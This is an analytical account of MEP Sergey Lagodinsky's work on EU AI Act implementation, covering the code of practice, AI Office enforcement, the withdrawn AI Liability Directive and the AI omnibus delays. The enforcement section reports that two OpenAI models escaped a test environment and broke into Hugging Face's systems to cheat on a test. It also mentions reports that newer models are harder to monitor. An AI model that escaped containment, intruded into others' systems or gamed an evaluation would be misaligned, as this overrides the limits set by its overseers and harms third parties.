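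On 25 March Lagodinsky and seven other negotiators of the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology. The signatories included van Sparrentak, Benifei, Hahn, Voss and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council during Spain's presidency. They wrote that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of the deal. Although the wording is the group's, the letter is a much clearer statement on general-purpose models than anything Lagodinsky said in 2023.

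The signatories argued that computing power and reach determine which models the stricter rules cover. Once a model is covered, they said, its maker must assess every kind of systemic risk in the Act, and the definition expressly includes harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole". They accused the drafters of confusing which models are covered with which risks must be assessed, by limiting mandatory assessment to risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities.

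The Act's preamble supports Lagodinsky and his colleagues by naming discrimination, disinformation and damage to democratic processes as examples of systemic risk. But their letter leaves out the start of the definition, which says a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. A drafter could fairly reply that much weaker models also discriminate. Lagodinsky and his colleagues probably had the better reading, because the drafters' version gives the definition's reference to fundamental rights little effect. Still, the text is less clear than they claimed.

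The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights and society when identifying the risks their model poses. The code lists only four risks that they must always assess: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. These rules improved on the March draft but fell well short of the demands in the letter.

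In a second letter, Lagodinsky, van Sparrentak, Benifei, Voss and McNamara complained that the Commission had allowed late changes that removed elements of public transparency and weakened risk assessment. They also asked why Parliament had not seen the final draft when most model makers reportedly had, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elsewhere, however, Benifei and McNamara welcomed the code as a compromise and a first layer of protection, as Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported. The technology industry lobby group CCIA Europe, by contrast, complained that the code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act.

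### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, request access to them and order changes. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when these powers took effect.

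Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. The incident counts against the view that the risk lies only in use. No customer had put the models to a risky purpose, so a law that bound only users would have held nobody responsible.

The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, which affected the EU, and what they have changed in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Requests for information are the mildest of its powers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several organisations and two members of Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or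 removal from the market. Lagodinsky is not among the signatories Uuk names, but the JURI opinion he steered in early 2026 includes amendments on AI agents and the AI Office.

The open letter also points out that the strictest duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check. Even the 10²⁵ threshold relies on self-reporting, because the AI Office normally learns from the maker how much computing power a model took to train. With 36 people, the office can probably examine a few models closely and must take the companies' word for much of the rest. None of the questions that Uuk lists is about elections or discrimination, the risks whose assessment Lagodinsky and his co-signatories had tried to make compulsory.

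## Enforcement, delayed deadlines and liability

Once the AI Act was law, Lagodinsky argued mostly about how it would work in practice. Much of what he said in 2025 and 2026 was based on the idea that companies need to know which rules apply and from when, and that victims need to know whom they can sue. He used this idea first to defend a liability law that the Commission was abandoning, then to criticise how the Commission wanted to delay the Act.

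### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Act sets rules for companies to prevent harm, but it gives victims no right to compensation. In September 2022, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make compensation claims easier. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and Lagodinsky objected that April in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025).

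Opponents of the AI Liability Directive said that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already served the same purpose. Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for certain kinds of harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The revised directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. The AI Liability Directive covered fault-based claims, which allege that someone was careless or broke a rule. People can also bring such claims against a company that only uses an AI system.

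Lagodinsky gave examples of harm that he thought product liability law would miss, and he was right about most of them. If AI damages equipment that a business uses only for work, the revised law does not cover the loss. If a sound product does harm because a company deployed it badly, there may be no defect to sue over. His example of a maker that fails to instruct users properly is weaker, because poor instructions can make a product defective.

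The 2022 proposal would have helped claimants in two steps. For example, a woman might suspect that a hiring tool rejected her because its maker never checked the training data for bias. She would first ask the maker for its records. If it refused, a court could order it to disclose them, provided her claim was plausible and she had made a reasonable effort to get the evidence elsewhere. If the maker defied the order, the court would presume that it had broken its duty to check the data.

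The second step dealt with causation. Even once the maker's failure was established, she would struggle to prove that it had lowered her score, because that happened inside the model. The court would therefore presume the link if it was reasonably likely. She would still have to show that the low score had harmed her, and the maker could rebut either presumption with evidence. Lagodinsky described these tools as disclosure duties and "rebuttable presumptions of fault". Strictly, the proposal presumed fault only when a defendant withheld evidence, and its main presumption concerned causation.

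Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, argued that more liability rules could stifle innovation and investment. Lagodinsky replied that uncertainty also deters investors, since a company cannot predict which of 27 national legal systems it will face or how inventive the judge will be. Neither gave figures, and Lagodinsky promised more than the directive would have delivered. It would have harmonised some rules of evidence, but left each country to define fault and damage and to keep rules more favourable to claimants. It would have helped victims much more than companies, which would still have faced 27 systems, though slightly more similar ones.

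Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, was rapporteur for IMCO's opinion on the directive. On 20 May 2025 the committee voted by 32 to 15 to reject the proposal outright, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Lagodinsky's examples counter the charge that the directive was superfluous. The charge that it was premature is harder to counter, because neither the Act's high-risk duties nor the revised product liability rules applied yet, and nobody could know what gaps they would leave. But waiting would also disadvantage people harmed in the meantime.

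### A delay with a movable end

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, so in the AI omnibus of November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties only after it had decided that standards or other guidance were ready. Companies would then have had six months for listed uses and twelve for products. Without a decision, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

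Lagodinsky responded in the plenary on 25 November 2025. According to a transcript republished by the German party Partei des Fortschritts, he called the delay for high-risk systems "understandable" but complained that "ending it at any moment makes planning impossible". He also objected that the Commission was reopening recent laws without an impact assessment.

The word "impossible" was too strong, since companies knew the latest possible dates. But six months is little time to document a system, test it and set up human oversight, and a cautious company would have had to prepare early for a decision that might never come. The Commission could answer that a fixed date may arrive before the standards are ready.

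In the same speech, Lagodinsky recalled that the Greens had proposed a digital enforcement agency, along with a one-stop shop and standard reporting tools for companies. He did not explain how the agency would work. A separate body might be less exposed to political pressure than the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. A month earlier, after the EU had fined Google, he had told Parliament that the AI Act was "not for sale" and said he hoped all the commissioners agreed.

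The omnibus gave more power to the Commission's own AI Office instead of creating the agency that the Greens had proposed. Besides its existing powers over models, the office now supervises most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises and fine companies. This brings enforcement closer to a one-stop shop.

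### Lagodinsky's draft and the committee's opinion

Lagodinsky's draft of JURI's opinion on the omnibus is dated 2 February (*Proyecto de opinión de la Comisión de Asuntos Jurídicos*, 2026, Spanish version). The committee adopted its opinion on 24 February, and the European Parliament (2026) published it with the main committees' report.

| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | JURI opinion, February 2026 | Omnibus as adopted |
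|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Movable, with latest dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | Fixed at the latest dates | Fixed at the latest dates |
| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Governments encourage companies to train staff | Governments support companies in training staff | Companies must take measures, but need not guarantee any level |
| Registration of listed systems that makers consider low-risk | Abolished | Kept | Kept, with a shorter form |
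| "Nudifiers" | No ban | Ban | Narrower ban |
| AI agents | No mention | Preamble confirms that the Act covers them | No such clarification |
| National authorities' referrals to the AI Office | No procedure | Reply within a "reasonable time" | Reply within four months |
| Micro-enterprises | No exemption | Exemption for some internal tools, and two extra years | Neither |
| Machinery | Stays under the Act's full duties | Moves to machinery law | Moves to machinery law, which must add AI requirements |
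| High-risk systems already on the market | Exempt unless significantly changed; public-sector systems comply by August 2030 | All comply by 31 August 2029 | Same as the Commission's proposal |

According to *The Digital Omnibus isn't a way to just buy time*, an analysis by the compliance training company VinciWorks, Lagodinsky himself proposed fixed dates and a ban on sexual deepfakes. He also proposed the clause on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making purchases with little supervision. The lawyer Vincent Fauchoux (2026) reported that the draft would have widened the Act's definition of an AI system to include "actions" as well as outputs. The committee moved the point to the preamble, which explains a law but creates no duties.

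The two summaries differ on AI literacy. VinciWorks reported that the draft kept companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, while Fauchoux reported that it replaced the duty with guidance. VinciWorks is probably right, because Fauchoux's version closely matches the Commission's reasoning, which such drafts print beside the proposed changes, and may have been taken from there by mistake. The adopted opinion did not keep a binding duty. Its preamble warns against "completely eliminating" the duty, but the article only has governments "support" companies, where the Commission had written "encourage".

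Neither summary mentions the relief for micro-enterprises or the move of machinery, and these changes probably came from other members. The relief would have exempted firms with fewer than ten employees from the high-risk duties for certain internal tools, such as stock management, and given them two more years for everything else. The other change took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime. Lagodinsky criticised changes of this kind five weeks after the vote. It is less clear who proposed keeping registration, letting national authorities refer suspected breaches to the AI Office, or setting the 2029 deadline for older systems.

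The opinion's contradictions also suggest that several people drafted it. One clause of its preamble says that the omnibus creates no new legal categories of AI, while another calls AI agents a "new category" of applications. A third says that the omnibus does not alter the Act's timelines, although the omnibus's main purpose was to change them. The committee also told the Commission to write substitutes for any missing standards by 2 December 2027, the day the first duties would begin.

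Lagodinsky voted for the resulting package, as did his fellow Green Tineke Strik and members of five other groups, from The Left to the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations. The six votes against came from the two other groups on the right. Lagodinsky's vote does not mean he agreed with every part of the package.

Lagodinsky declared input from 15 organisations, including Volkswagen, Philips, OpenAI, Adobe, Bitkom and the job site Indeed. Thirteen were companies or business associations. The other two were vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, and the Mozilla Foundation. He listed no digital rights group. The declaration does not link any organisation to a particular clause, so it does not show which of them persuaded him.

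### A hiring tool sold in November 2027

The delay made an existing exemption in the Act more important. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin do not have to comply unless their makers significantly change the design. Speaking to Soares (2026) for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Lagodinsky called this "a loophole" and warned that it gave companies a reason to sell their riskiest systems early, because those carry the most duties.

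Suppose a tool that ranks job applicants first goes on sale on 15 November 2027, 17 days before the Act's high-risk duties begin. Under the omnibus as adopted, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, private employers can use it indefinitely without those duties applying. According to the regulation's preamble, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" went on sale, so an employer who buys the unchanged tool in 2031 still gets an exempt product. A rival whose identical tool comes out on 15 December 2027 must comply from the first day.

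The exemption ends if the maker significantly changes the design. Hiring software changes often, so many tools will probably lose the exemption within a few years. But this rule gives the maker a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the rankings fairer. If a public authority is meant to use the tool, the maker and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

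Under JURI's proposal, the tool would have had to comply by 31 August 2029, about 21 months after its first sale, regardless of who used it. That would have removed most of the advantage of selling early. However, the proposal conflicted with another part of the same opinion, which postponed the smallest makers' duties until December 2029.

One can reasonably argue for exempting older products, because companies sold them lawfully and EU safety rules do not usually force manufacturers to rebuild products already in use. That argument makes more sense for a toaster than for software that will assess thousands of new applicants after the rules take effect. JURI's date would have given makers time to adapt without exempting them permanently.

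Lagodinsky's criticism also applies to the 2024 Act that he helped negotiate, which already exempted older systems used by private companies. The omnibus gave companies 16 more months to bring hiring tools to market under that exemption, and they know exactly when the period ends because the omnibus set a fixed date, as he had asked.

A rejected applicant still has rights in the meantime. Data protection law limits fully automated decisions, and EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof to an employer once there are facts that suggest discrimination. But those facts are hard for her to get. The AI Liability Directive might have helped her get the maker's records, but an exempt maker would have had fewer duties to break and perhaps fewer records to hand over.

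### The law and its critics

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the omnibus on 7 May 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), gives only the totals, not how Lagodinsky voted. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

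Several of JURI's points became law, though not necessarily because of JURI or Lagodinsky. By spring, fixed dates had broad support in both Parliament and the Council, as did a ban on nudifiers, which are AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

JURI would have banned any system that "can" produce such images, which might have included ordinary image generators. The final ban is more precise, covering systems made to produce such images and those that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The law also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material, on similar terms. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe had warned, as Soares reported, that checking consent could threaten people's privacy. The law largely leaves companies to deal with that problem.

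Digital rights groups opposed the whole omnibus. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) called it "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". Amnesty International's *AI Omnibus deal lawmakers should reject a rollback of AI safeguards*, a joint appeal with EDRi and others, added that the omnibus made reopening "hard-won fundamental rights protections" seem normal. Lagodinsky had also complained about reopening settled laws, but he accepted a delay and worked on the terms of that delay.

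The law firm Kennedys took a milder view of the Commission's original proposal. In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, it described the changes as mainly about timing and procedure, with the substantive duties unchanged. That is true of systems that come to market after the new deadlines, but a change in timing can remove the duties for an exempt hiring tool.

Industry groups wanted deeper cuts, arguing that makers of medical devices, toys, radio equipment and other regulated products should not have to follow the AI Act on top of their own sector's rules. Lagodinsky told Soares that such proposals were "very dangerous", because existing product laws lack safeguards specific to AI. He said companies active in several sectors would also face several sets of requirements, which would create the uncertainty that simplification was meant to remove.

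His first argument is stronger for toys than for machinery. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, gave the example of a chatbot doll that tells a child to do something harmful, a risk that toy safety law might not yet cover. But when JURI justified moving machinery in its opinion, it pointed out that machinery law already had safety requirements for self-learning machines.

The omnibus moved only machinery to sector rules, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. For other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's duties can be limited because sector rules protect people equally well. This gives industry another chance to seek exemptions, which critics such as Lagodinsky can again oppose.

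Lagodinsky has also become JURI's rapporteur for an opinion on the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposed law to strengthen Europe's cloud and AI industry. The European Parliament's *Latest documents* page dates his draft opinion to 8 October 2026. By 12 November, amendments were numbered up to 903.
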